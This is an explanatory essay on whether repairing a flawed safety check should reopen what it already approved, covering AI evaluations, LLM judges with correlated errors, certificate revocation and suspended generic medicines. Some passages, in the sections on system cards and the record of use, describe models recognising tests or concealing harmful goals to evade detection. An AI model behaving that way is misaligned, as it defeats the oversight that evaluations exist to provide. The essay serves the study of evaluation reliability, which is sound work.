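# Why repairing a flawed safety check does not repair what it approved

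## What a check approves, and what its repair leaves unchanged

After training its language model GPT-3, OpenAI found a bug in the filter that should have removed test questions from the training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that retraining on corrected text would have cost too much, so OpenAI left the model unchanged.

Many decisions about AI systems depend on a test, review or filter, and people sometimes discover that it is flawed only after relying on it for months or years. Fixing the flaw is often easier than dealing with what was already approved. A repaired filter sorts the next batch of text correctly, but it doesn't change the text that passed earlier or a model that has already learned from that text. There are three broad views of what should happen to the earlier approvals: let them stand, suspend them until they are rechecked, or recheck the riskiest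 first.

A few terms make the problem easier to state:

- A check is any test, review or filter whose result decides whether people accept a model, a dataset or a score.
- A repair is a change to the check that removes a known flaw from its future decisions.
- The approved stock is everything that the check passed before its repair and that people still use.
- A missed defect is a real fault in an item that the flawed check passed.
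- Re-review means examining an approved item again, with the repaired check or with another one.
- Provenance is the record of what went into an item, how its makers produced it, and which version of which check passed it.

Approval takes a different form for a model, a dataset and a score. A developer approves a model by releasing it, usually with a system card, which reports the tests behind the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, and concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A missed defect would be a dangerous ability or tendency that the tests should have revealed. For a filtered dataset, approval is the decision to keep a document, and a defect is a document that the filter should have removed. A test score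 counts as approved once people publish it and compare other models with it. It is defective if a correct test would have given a materially different number.

### How many defects the approved stock holds

Let p be the share of submitted items that are defective, s the share of defects that the check catches, and t the share of sound items that it passes. Defective items that get through make up p(1 − s) of everything submitted, and sound items that get through make up (1 − p)t. The chance that an approved item is defective is therefore

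p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)t]

If 50 of 1,000 items are defective, a check that catches 60% of defects and passes every sound item will stop 30 defective items and approve the other 20 along with the 950 sound ones. Of the 970 approved items, 2.1% are defective.

Now someone repairs the check so that it catches 95% of defects. If the next 1,000 items resemble the first, only two or three defective ones get through, but the original 20 are still in use. The defect rate across both batches drops to about 1.2%, and nearly nine in ten of the remaining defects date from before the repair. The repaired check would take eight batches to let through as many defects as the old one did in one. The repair affects only new approvals, so the items already approved stay as they are unless someone goes back to them or retires them.

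Re-checking all 970 approved items with a check that catches 95% of the missed defects finds 19 of them, or one for about every 51 items re-checked. If that check also wrongly flags 2% of sound items, it raises 19 false alarms, so half of the items it flags are sound.

The effect of the flaw depends heavily on p, which nobody observes directly. In the table, the flawed check stays the same and only the number of defective items among the 1,000 submitted changes.

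| Defective items submitted | Items approved | Missed defects among them | Re-checks per find if re-review catches 95% of these | Re-checks per find if it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 997 | 2 (0.2%) | 525 | 997 |
| 50 | 970 | 20 (2.1%) | 51 | 97 |
| 200 | 880 | 80 (9.1%) | 12 | 22 |

Someone who expects the top row will probably want to leave old approvals alone, unlike someone who expects the bottom row. The decision also depends on how much harm one missed defect can do, which the formula does not include.

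For documents in a dataset, these percentages come from counting. A developer releases only a few models, so the 2.1% for any one model is a degree of belief, and people can reasonably disagree about it.

Manufacturers often inspect a sample from a delivery and accept or reject the whole lot on the result. Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling* gives the standard names for the two possible mistakes. Producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good lot, and consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. In its worked example, the inspection plan accepts a lot with 1.5% defective items 95% of the time, and a lot with 10% defective items 10% of the time. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* adds that a lot may contain defective items even when the sample contained none. So a factory's approved stock contains some defects even when the inspection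 works as designed, and a flaw in the inspection adds more.

### Blind spots that survive the repair

The figure of 19 finds holds only if the new check works as well on the defects the old one missed as on any others, and often it doesn't. If the repaired check shares the old one's blind spot and catches only half of those defects, re-review finds 10, at 97 re-checks per find. The other 10 have now passed twice, so people will probably trust them more than before.

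A check like this can look good when its makers test it. Suppose it catches all 30 defects that the old check caught and 10 of the 20 that the old check missed. Its overall catch rate is 80%, up from 60%, and it will score even higher if the makers test it only on defects they already knew about. But the relevant rate for items the old check already approved is 50%, and measuring that rate requires a set of defects that the old check missed.

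Shared blind spots matter in AI because developers increasingly use one language model to grade another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on questions about what follows from a short text, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If k judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, the panel is equivalent to about k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] independent votes. On the main set of questions φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 votes, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

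People disagree on many of these questions, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli got nearly the same result, 2.0 votes, on a task where the judges picked the better of two answers.

Adding a second judge from a different provider may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of automated grader, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper covers only two decision models, which it calls too few to generalize from.

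*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a strong model's answers to grade weaker models. When both had made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct, so the weaker models looked better than they were, especially those from the judge's own provider or family. Looking for contradictions in the judges' answers will not always expose a shared error, because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that an internally consistent one produces no contradictions. When an old check and its replacement agree about an item, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless there is reason to think they make different mistakes.

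### Items revised until they pass

The formula treats p as fixed, but developers choose what they submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) describes drug approval as a game between a regulator and a company. The company has private information from its early research and decides whether to pay for a clinical trial, which typically costs millions of dollars. If the regulator ignores the company's profit motive, the company can exploit this. When approval is valuable enough and the test lax enough, the company can expect to profit from submitting a product that probably does not work. A weak check can therefore attract more defects as well as catch fewer of them.

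Companies can also try more than once, which by itself changes the approved stock. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) models a regulator that either approves a product or asks for more evidence, and a developer that then continues or gives up. Suppose each of the 50 defective items has a 40% chance of passing on any attempt, purely by luck, and its developer may try three times. The chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. About 39 defective items are then approved instead of 20, and the defect rate of the approved stock roughly doubles, to 4%.

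Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried a version of this on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models landed between them in the ranking. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the gap was well within the noise, but a provider that can test in private and publish only its best result gets to keep the lucky draw. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. (Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

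More often, developers change the item between attempts. The change may remove the whole fault or only the part that the check can detect. Car makers did some of both. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars in the United States, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Thirteen manufacturers then altered the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes tests in which engineers crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger's side instead. Only one would have earned a good rating for that side. The worst, a Toyota RAV4, had up to 13 inches more intrusion into the cabin than on the driver's side.

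The drivers of these cars were better protected, so the check had worked on the side it tested. IIHS tested two SUVs on the passenger's side in an older crash test with a wider overlap, and both did well. This didn't surprise IIHS engineers, because countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car.

When developers can retry a check until an item passes, the defects left in approved items tend to be the kinds the check does not look for, so those items are not a random sample of what developers could have built. An item that passed on its tenth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on its first. If the records omit failed attempts, reviewers cannot tell the two apart.

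AI developers routinely test a model more than once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several snapshots from different points in training, as well as on the final candidate. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to an earlier case of this practice, in the system card for Claude 4. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots, used the results to steer training, and stopped once enough of the tests passed. A model produced this way is certain to pass, so passing is weak evidence about it, and the released model could be a "lucky roll" that would fail similar tests nobody had used.

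One of the card's co-authors replied in the same discussion that the real rule was closer to carrying on until no remaining issue seemed severe enough to justify delaying the launch. They added that Anthropic had not held any tests back entirely until the end, but had done enough along those lines not to be concerned. Another co-author denied that the company had trained hard against its alignment tests, but conceded that replacing fixed tests with an adaptive search for bad behaviour would not remove the problem, because a developer can also keep revising until the search finds nothing. Neither side disputes that repeated testing can make a pass weaker evidence, but nobody in the exchange had measured how much it weakened this one.

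### When a low score is what approves

Models are approved for high scores on ordinary ability tests, but for low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes or working for long stretches without supervision. A grader that wrongly rejects correct answers therefore makes a good model less likely to pass an ordinary test, but makes a dangerous model more likely to be released. Suppose a developer holds back any model that solves at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. If a model solves 60% of them but the grader rejects three in ten of its correct answers, the model scores 42% and is released.

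OpenAI met this problem with SWE-bench, a set of real software faults that a model must fix. The company used it as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. OpenAI hired software developers to review the tasks, and they flagged 61.1% of them because the automatic tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 33.2% on a cleaned set, up from 16% on the original. Part of the rise could have come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose within individual bands of difficulty, so OpenAI concluded that the original had underestimated what models could do. The low score favored release, though it may not have changed any verdict, since OpenAI also used other tests.

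The repair was incomplete. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks in the cleaned set that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. An audit that starts from failures tends to catch graders that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass.

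Which runs to audit therefore depends on whether success or failure on the test counts as approval. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 recorded runs in which AI agents operated web and desktop software, all of which the benchmark had marked as failures. Those would be the right runs to audit for a danger test, because a run wrongly marked as a failure makes a model seem harmless. For a published ability score, the missed defects are among the runs marked as successes, and the paper states that those still need to be audited.

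A check that is only too strict rejects some sound items but approves no defective ones. Its mistakes are all among the rejected items, so re-reviewing the approved ones would be wasted effort. It is therefore worth establishing whether a flawed check let any defects through before deciding what to do about its old approvals.

### Flawed checks and sound items

Learning that a check was flawed should raise people's estimate of how many approved items are defective, but it doesn't show that any particular item is. In the example of 1,000 items, people who believed that the check caught 95% of defects would have expected about 0.3% of the approved items to be defective. Once they learn that it caught only 60%, they should expect 2.1%, about eight times as many, though nearly 98% of the approved items are still sound.

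A re-run of some security tests shows the difference. Language models had done poorly on CyberSecEval2, Meta's benchmark of how well they find and exploit certain software faults. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, then gave models better tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* quotes them as saying that this improved performance by up to 20 times, with a full score on one group of tests. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that scores on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. It calls Meta's reasoning, that the low scores ruled out dangerous abilities, "totally wrong". It also states that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, which means the approval was right even though the reasoning behind it was bad.

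*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the same distinction about a more recent model. Its author doubts several of the measures behind Anthropic's verdict of "very low" alignment risk, partly because the model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and partly because the models judging it are very similar to it. In the author's view, none of these doubts individually indicates that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence justifies. Someone who agrees has lost a reason to trust the model but has gained no direct evidence against it. They have to rely instead on how the model behaves in use, how often similar models have the defect in question, and what a better test would find.

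## The case for letting old approvals stand

On the most lenient of the three views, people should repair the check, apply it to new submissions, and reopen an old approval only when they have evidence that the item is causing harm. Someone can hold this view and still admit that some approved items are defective, if they believe that the effort of looking for the defects outweighs the benefit, or that ordinary use will expose the serious ones anyway.

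### Finality

Courts face the same choice whenever they adopt a fairer procedure, because people convicted under the old one are still in prison. In *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners* (1963), the legal scholar Paul Bator argued that the mere possibility of error cannot be a reason to reopen a case, because every later court could also be wrong and the law has to treat some decision as final. Repaired AI checks can also be wrong. OpenAI cleaned up SWE-bench and later found serious faults in the cleaned version, so a developer who reopened every approval after every repair might never finish.

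The U.S. Supreme Court quoted Bator in *Teague v. Lane* (1989). Jury pools already had to represent a fair cross-section of the community, and Teague, a prisoner, argued that the jury itself should too. His conviction had become final in 1983, and he was challenging it through habeas corpus, a procedure used after the ordinary appeals have ended. In the leading opinion, four of the nine justices declined to decide whether he was right, because the new rule would not have applied to him anyway. Under their approach, new rules of procedure would cover future trials and appeals still in progress, but generally not closed cases.

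The four justices thought that punishment deters less if no conviction is ever final, and that states should not have to keep defending convictions that met the standards of their day. They also agreed with an earlier argument that the threat of later review gives trial courts a reason to follow the rules, and that judging them by the rules in force at the time is enough to do this. The argument applies well to AI developers, who can only run tests that already exist.

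The opinion made an exception for procedures without which an accurate conviction is much less likely, though the justices doubted that many such procedures were left to discover. The Court never found a new rule that qualified, and it abolished the exception in *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021).

But *Teague* protects trials that followed the rules of their time. A prisoner whose trial broke those rules can still seek review on that ground. The ruling therefore supports leaving a model alone when its developer later adopts a stricter test, but much less so when the original test never worked as intended. The faulty filter behind GPT-3, for instance, fell short of OpenAI's own standard.

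Judges have not always ranked finality so high, either. In *Fay v. Noia*, decided the same year Bator's article appeared, the U.S. Supreme Court held that conventional ideas of finality could not defeat a prisoner's claim to full federal review of constitutional rights. In a 1988 paper, the law professor Graham Hughes contrasted two models of review. In one, a plausible claim is enough to reopen a case. In the other, courts put economy and finality first, partly because every prisoner has an obvious interest in trying again. That worry applies poorly to AI, because a developer usually gains from letting an approval stand, and the people a defect would hurt often don't know the check was flawed.

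### Reliance

People build on what a check has approved. Companies write software around a particular model, researchers compare new results with a published score, and developers train several models on one dataset. Withdrawing an approved item disrupts the work of people who had no part in the mistake.

Before *Teague*, the U.S. Supreme Court weighed reliance case by case. It considered a new rule's purpose, how far states had relied on the old rule, and how much disruption applying the new one retroactively would cause. The results were inconsistent. The Court gave Ernesto Miranda the benefit of its 1966 ruling on police warnings but refused it to another defendant whose appeal was also still open.

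The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 protected reliance much more broadly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could review new chemicals before they went on sale, but some 62,000 existing ones stayed on the market without review, an arrangement known as grandfathering. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, write that people mistook this for approval, and that manufacturers built complicated supply chains around the chemicals. (Their law firm advises chemical companies.)

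In principle EPA could still act on evidence of harm, but such evidence was hard to get. Before the agency could order a manufacturer to test a chemical, it had to find that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or entered the environment in substantial quantities. EPA therefore often needed some evidence of risk before it could order tests. It issued only 130 testing rules in over 30 years.

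Strong evidence was not always enough to end an existing use. In 1989 EPA tried to ban nearly all asbestos products. Two years later a federal appeals court set aside most of the ban because the agency had not adequately considered less burdensome measures. As Bergeson and Engler describe it, the court upheld the ban only for uses that were not ongoing at the time, which nobody was relying on. Reliance grows the longer an approval stands, so while it is a reason not to withdraw old approvals, it is also a reason to review approvals early.

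In 2016 Congress reversed the policy and required EPA to evaluate existing chemicals by fixed deadlines. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in 2023 that the agency had missed most of them. Almost ten years after the reform, Bergeson and Engler counted 15 final evaluations and final rules for five chemicals, all of which were in litigation. According to EPA's *Now Available* (2022), 42,039 chemicals were in active commercial use. A consent decree requires the agency to complete eleven evaluations in 2026. It had finished one by midyear, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

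A supporter of leaving old approvals alone could fairly cite this as a warning about reopening thousands of cases at once. However, the evaluations that EPA did finish found real problems. Beveridge & Diamond list 14 chemicals for which the agency must now propose restrictions, which is required only after an evaluation finds an unreasonable risk. EPA starts with the chemicals it considers high-priority, so the rest of the inventory is probably safer, but the 1976 law set no timetable for examining any of them.

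The EU's AI Act also treats products already on the market more leniently than new ones. Its strictest ordinary requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The transitional rules are in *Article 111*, which lawmakers amended through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus.

| What is already on the market | On the market before | What its provider must do |
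|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 | Nothing new unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 | Nothing new unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The date for their type, as above | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
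| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

The Act's bans apply to old systems too. For high-risk systems, the Omnibus moved the cut-off from 2 August 2026 to 16 or 24 months later, which exempts anything launched in that time. The European Union also clarified that a provider who lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same design without new certification, so the number of exempt units can keep growing after the new rules begin. Providers also have a reason not to improve an old system, because a significant design change makes it subject to the full requirements.

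Older general-purpose models get two extra years to comply, rather than a lasting exemption. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* calls this sensible, given the time and effort that compliance takes. The European Commission (2025) added in guidelines that providers need not retrain these models, or make them unlearn material, when this is impossible for past actions, when information about the training data is missing, or when retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify each case. This is reasonable for a company that cannot recreate lost records, but companies that kept poor records may also have less to do.

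Both laws introduced a new check rather than repairing a faulty one, so existing products had never passed any version of it. Someone who relied on an approval, even a mistaken one, arguably has a better claim to protection than someone who relied on the absence of a rule.

The European Union set a lower bar for reopening approvals of a different kind. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises some AI systems, can close an investigation in return for binding promises from a company. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its promises or supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. None of these grounds requires proof of harm. However, they do not include a mistake in the Office's own testing, which would be the closest parallel to a flawed check.

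### The record of use

A defender of an old approval can also cite the item's record since release. In the earlier example, 20 of 970 approved items were defective. Suppose nine in ten defective items cause a visible incident within a year and sound items never do. Then 2 of the 952 items with no incident in their first year are defective, or 0.2%. A re-review that caught half of the 20 defective items would leave 10 among 960, or 1%. Users also try things that no tester thought of, so use may reveal defects that the test misses.

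However, if only one defective item in ten would cause a visible incident, 18 of the remaining 968 items are defective. That rate, 1.9%, is hardly better than the original 2.1%. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how likely a defect was to cause a visible incident.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses this type of argument to assess a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company believes that its earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, could not have hidden their behavior well enough to pursue harmful goals across heavy use without leaving signs. It has seen no such signs, so it infers that its methods tend not to produce models that consistently pursue dangerous goals. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than it did for earlier releases, because the jump in ability was larger.

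Anthropic also describes a case where the argument fails. A model with harmful goals might avoid acting on them for fear of detection, or act only in ways that nobody notices for many months after release. The company considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. But the argument depends on a model being unable to hide its defects, so it weakens as models become more capable.

Even without concealment, a record of harmless use can miss rare harms. If the chance of harm in each use is r, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A million conversations without harm therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three in a million. At a billion conversations a year, that still allows up to about 3,000 harmful ones. If people notice only one harmful conversation in a hundred, the bound rises to about 300 in a million.

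The calculation also assumes that future use will resemble past use. A model that has answered questions for a year has little record of running software unsupervised, yet a customer can switch it to that work in an afternoon by connecting it to new tools.

Some harms take a long time to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, typically develops decades after exposure, so several years without illness among users of a new asbestos product would have been weak evidence that the product was safe. Similarly, a security hole that a model writes into a program may cause no harm until an attacker finds it.

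The argument is very weak for datasets and scores. People can use an inflated benchmark score for years without incident because nothing breaks when the number is wrong. A bad document in a training set may affect a model's behaviour, but users who see that behaviour can rarely trace it to the document.

### Replacement

New models arrive quickly; Anthropic released both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. A reviewer with limited time may reasonably prefer to examine the next model, which will probably be more capable and get more use than the old one. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk in a model of that ability, but that the same rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

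Suppose re-reviewing a model takes three months and use stays constant until its retirement. If the model has six months left in service, re-review can prevent at most half of the remaining harm. With 24 months left, it can prevent up to seven-eighths. In practice, many users move to the successor soon after its release, which further lowers the benefit of re-reviewing the old model.

Still, developers often keep old models available for a long time. OpenAI offered the original GPT-3 models to software developers until January 2024, about three and a half years after launch and nearly ten months after it released GPT-4. GPT-4 stayed in ChatGPT until April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o appeared, and OpenAI kept it available to developers for longer. Anthropic retired Claude 2.1 in July 2025, 16 months after releasing Claude 3. In each case, a three-month re-review begun when the successor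 arrived would have finished with most of the model's remaining service still ahead.

The replacement argument also conflicts with the argument from reliance. If customers would be hurt by losing an old model, its developer will probably keep it running long enough for a re-review to be useful. If they can switch easily, a re-review is less useful, but suspending the model would also do less harm.

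A developer cannot fully retire a model once its weights are public. Anyone who downloaded Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 can still run it, and Meta cannot recall the copies. Reviewing such a model again cannot remove it from use, though it can still warn the people who run it. If a successor has inherited the old model's defect, for instance through shared training data, replacing the old model does not remove the problem either.

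## The case for suspending approvals until they are re-checked

People trust an approved item because they believe somebody examined it properly. If the examination did not work, they have no more reason to trust the item than one nobody examined. No drug regulator would let a company sell an untested medicine just because most medicines turn out to be safe. Supporters of suspension think the same should apply to a medicine or a model whose test was worthless, and that its owner should withdraw it until a re-review with a working check is finished.

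Supporters can accept that most approved items are sound, as about 98% were in the earlier example of 1,000 items, and still argue that the owner should have to find out which ones are not. The owner usually has the records, money and access that a re-review needs, and profits while the item stays in use. Owners have little reason to hurry a re-review while they can keep selling, and suspension gives them a strong one. It also avoids the problem EPA had with old chemicals, where it often needed evidence of risk before it could order tests.

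Whether suspension does less harm overall depends on three quantities. Let q be the chance that an approved item is defective, H the harm that a defective item would do while the re-review goes on, and C the cost of doing without a sound item for the same time. Suspension has the lower expected cost when

qH > (1 − q)C, or H/C > (1 − q)/q

If 20 of 970 approved items are defective, suspending them all is justified only if a defective item does at least about 48 times as much harm as the absence of a sound one. The required ratio falls to ten if 80 of 880 are defective, and rises to almost 500 if 2 of 997 are. Someone who wants to suspend everything must therefore think that defects are common, or that they are much worse than an interruption. They can add that nobody knows q well just after discovering a flaw, and that the harm from a defect is often irreversible, whereas a suspension can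 be lifted.

### Web certificates

A browser uses a website's certificate to confirm it has reached the real site. Companies and nonprofits known as certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site's domain name. The authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum (2026). Under the current rules, an authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if it obtains evidence that its check of domain control "should not be relied upon". It has five days for most other breaches of the rules.

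Both deadlines apply even if nobody has misused the certificate. The rules also prohibit an authority from suspending a certificate. Revocation is permanent, so the site's owner has to get a new certificate, which takes minutes if the owner has automated the process and much longer otherwise.

In 2020 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, had to apply these rules to about three million certificates at once. A domain's owner can publish a CAA record naming the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it. At Let's Encrypt, proof that someone controlled a domain stayed valid for 30 days, but the CAA record had to be looked up again if the last lookup was more than eight hours old. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) explains that when a request covered several domains that needed a second lookup, the software picked one of them and looked it up several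 times. It could therefore miss a new CAA record that barred Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates for one of the others.

Engineers confirmed the bug at 03:08 UTC on 29 February, stopped issuing certificates two minutes later, and had a fix running by 05:22. By their first estimate, the bug had existed since the previous July. Dealing with the certificates already issued took another three months.

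In *Let's Encrypt*, a thread on the public bug tracker of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, a representative with the username jaas asked for an exemption from mass revocation. Jaas argued that a wrong approval required an unlikely sequence of events, and that revoking millions of certificates would cause huge and needless disruption. Mozilla replied that it does not grant exceptions. An authority that misses the deadline must decide for itself that revocation would do more harm, explain why the situation is exceptional, and publish a timetable for the remaining certificates. In its guidance, Mozilla specifically rejects the explanation that the authority does not consider the certificates a security risk.

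By the deadline on 5 March, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56% of those affected. It chose certificates that their owners had already replaced, that seemed unused, or that belonged to domains whose records now barred it from issuing certificates. It left the other 1,336,893 valid. About two-thirds of these were still in use, and it was unclear whether the rest were.

Let's Encrypt argued that revoking so many sound certificates could not only inconvenience people but also weaken their protection against bad ones. Visitors who met an error page would search for a way around it, and the top search result for one such error in Firefox explained how to turn off revocation checks. Few would turn the checks back on, and many would learn to ignore similar warnings. Let's Encrypt instead looked for newly replaced certificates twice a week and revoked those. Because its certificates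 lasted only 90 days, the last affected certificates had expired or been revoked by 29 May.

When Let's Encrypt found the bug, only 445 of the three million certificates, or about one in 6,850, belonged to domains whose records forbade it to issue them. The number of defects the check missed may differ, because an owner could have added such a record after the certificate was issued or removed one before the count. But if the count is roughly right, revoking every certificate made sense only if a bad one would do thousands of times as much harm as the sudden loss of a good one. Let's Encrypt found the 445 by looking up the records again, and revoked those certificates on time.

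Let's Encrypt had five days to revoke the certificates, but the forum now lists a failure to check CAA records correctly among the reasons for revocation within 24 hours.

Heartbleed, a much worse problem in 2014, had shown what happens when old certificates stay valid unless someone acts. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt connections. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include the secret key belonging to the site's certificate. Anyone with that key could impersonate the site, even after the site had fixed its software. The certificates could no longer be trusted, even though the authorities' checks had worked properly. Site owners therefore had to install the fix, obtain a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

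In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues studied the million most popular websites. Three weeks after the announcement of Heartbleed, about 90% of the vulnerable sites had fixed their software, but owners had replaced only 26.7% of the 107,712 certificates whose keys might have leaked. In 60% of the replacements prompted by Heartbleed, nobody had revoked the old certificate, so anyone who had stolen its key could still use it. In 4.1%, the owner had kept the old key, so the new certificate was no safer than the old one. Some of the unrevoked certificates would not expire until 2020.

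*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, found that only 10% of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those that did kept the old key. Ignorance probably explains part of this. Dumitraș (2014) thought that many administrators did not understand the danger of getting a new certificate without revoking the old one.

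Nobody knows how many keys attackers stole, because the software kept no record of the messages they used. Durumeric and colleagues searched network traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks from before the announcement. Attempts began within a day of it and eventually came from almost 700 sources. An authority that waited for proof that a particular key had leaked would usually never have received that proof. This is perhaps the best practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the owner, because if a defect leaves no trace, a rule that requires evidence of it will leave nearly every defective item in use.

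The same study gives a small example of a bad default. The team's scanner recorded every site as safe until a test showed otherwise, so a site whose test timed out also counted as safe. As a result, it missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable hosts. When the team later measured whether warning site owners had helped, it counted a server as safe only if repeated scans agreed.

### Generic medicines

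A company can sell a generic medicine in the European Union without repeating all the trials of the original. It usually has to show bioequivalence, meaning that its product releases the same amount of the active substance in the body. Many companies hire contractors to run bioequivalence studies, so one unreliable contractor can undermine hundreds of approvals.

This has happened at least twice. French inspectors found that heart recordings from some studies at GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, India, had been manipulated over at least five years. At another Indian contractor, Synapse Labs, Spanish inspectors found more than 20 studies in which pairs of volunteers had overlapping curves for the level of the drug in their blood, as if someone had copied the data. The table gives the outcomes from the European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences* and *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*.

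| | GVK Biosciences, 2015 | Synapse Labs, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | About 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines | Over 400 medicines |
| Kept | About 300 | About 35, plus one after an appeal |
| Suspended, or refused if not yet approved | About 700 | All the others |
| Medicines that a country considers critical | May stay, with new data due in 12 months | May stay for up to 24 months, with new data due in 12 |

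The agency suspended these medicines because nobody had reliably shown that they were equivalent to the originals. It had no evidence that any of them had harmed patients or failed to work. Companies could not use Synapse data alone to keep an existing approval or to obtain a new one.

The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024) explains why its scientific committee rejected most of the companies' reasons for keeping their approvals. Some companies noted that regulators from several countries, including the US Food and Drug Administration, had inspected the contractor, Synapse, and found it compliant. The committee answered that an inspection can miss serious violations. Other companies had searched the study data for copied curves and found almost none. But Synapse's system for preventing and detecting errors had failed, so other kinds of failure were possible, and no further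 analysis of unreliable data could settle the matter.

The companies also argued that doctors and patients had not reported problems with the medicines. The committee replied that such reports might not reveal a lack of equivalence and could not replace a study. This seems right for many of these products, because if a generic blood-pressure tablet delivers too little of the drug, a doctor will probably raise the dose or try something else before suspecting the manufacturer.

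The committee wrote that it could not rule out "beyond reasonable doubt" that violations had affected the studies. A reasonable doubt was enough to end an approval, and the company had to remove that doubt, as a prosecutor must in a criminal trial.

Medicines kept their approvals when independent evidence supported them. Two companies kept theirs for metformin, a diabetes drug, because another contractor had tested the highest and lowest strengths and only the middle one depended on Synapse. Several makers of the cancer drug sunitinib kept theirs because the most important study had been done elsewhere. The committee had accepted one strength of a combined diabetes tablet, but on appeal it refused to consider new arguments for another strength because they had arrived after its first opinion. Some perfectly good medicines may therefore have been suspended because their owners made their case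 too late.

The share of medicines that kept their approval, roughly 30% for GVK and 9% for Synapse, reflects how often a company had other evidence, not how many medicines were defective.

The agency was also slower than the strict principle suggests. Spain requested the Synapse review in June 2023, after inspections in 2020 and 2022. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024), the binding decision came on 24 May 2024. The agency gave companies several months to produce evidence, then suspended the medicines that still lacked it. As a result, medicines with good evidence were not interrupted, but the others stayed approved in the meantime unless a national regulator acted sooner.

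### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

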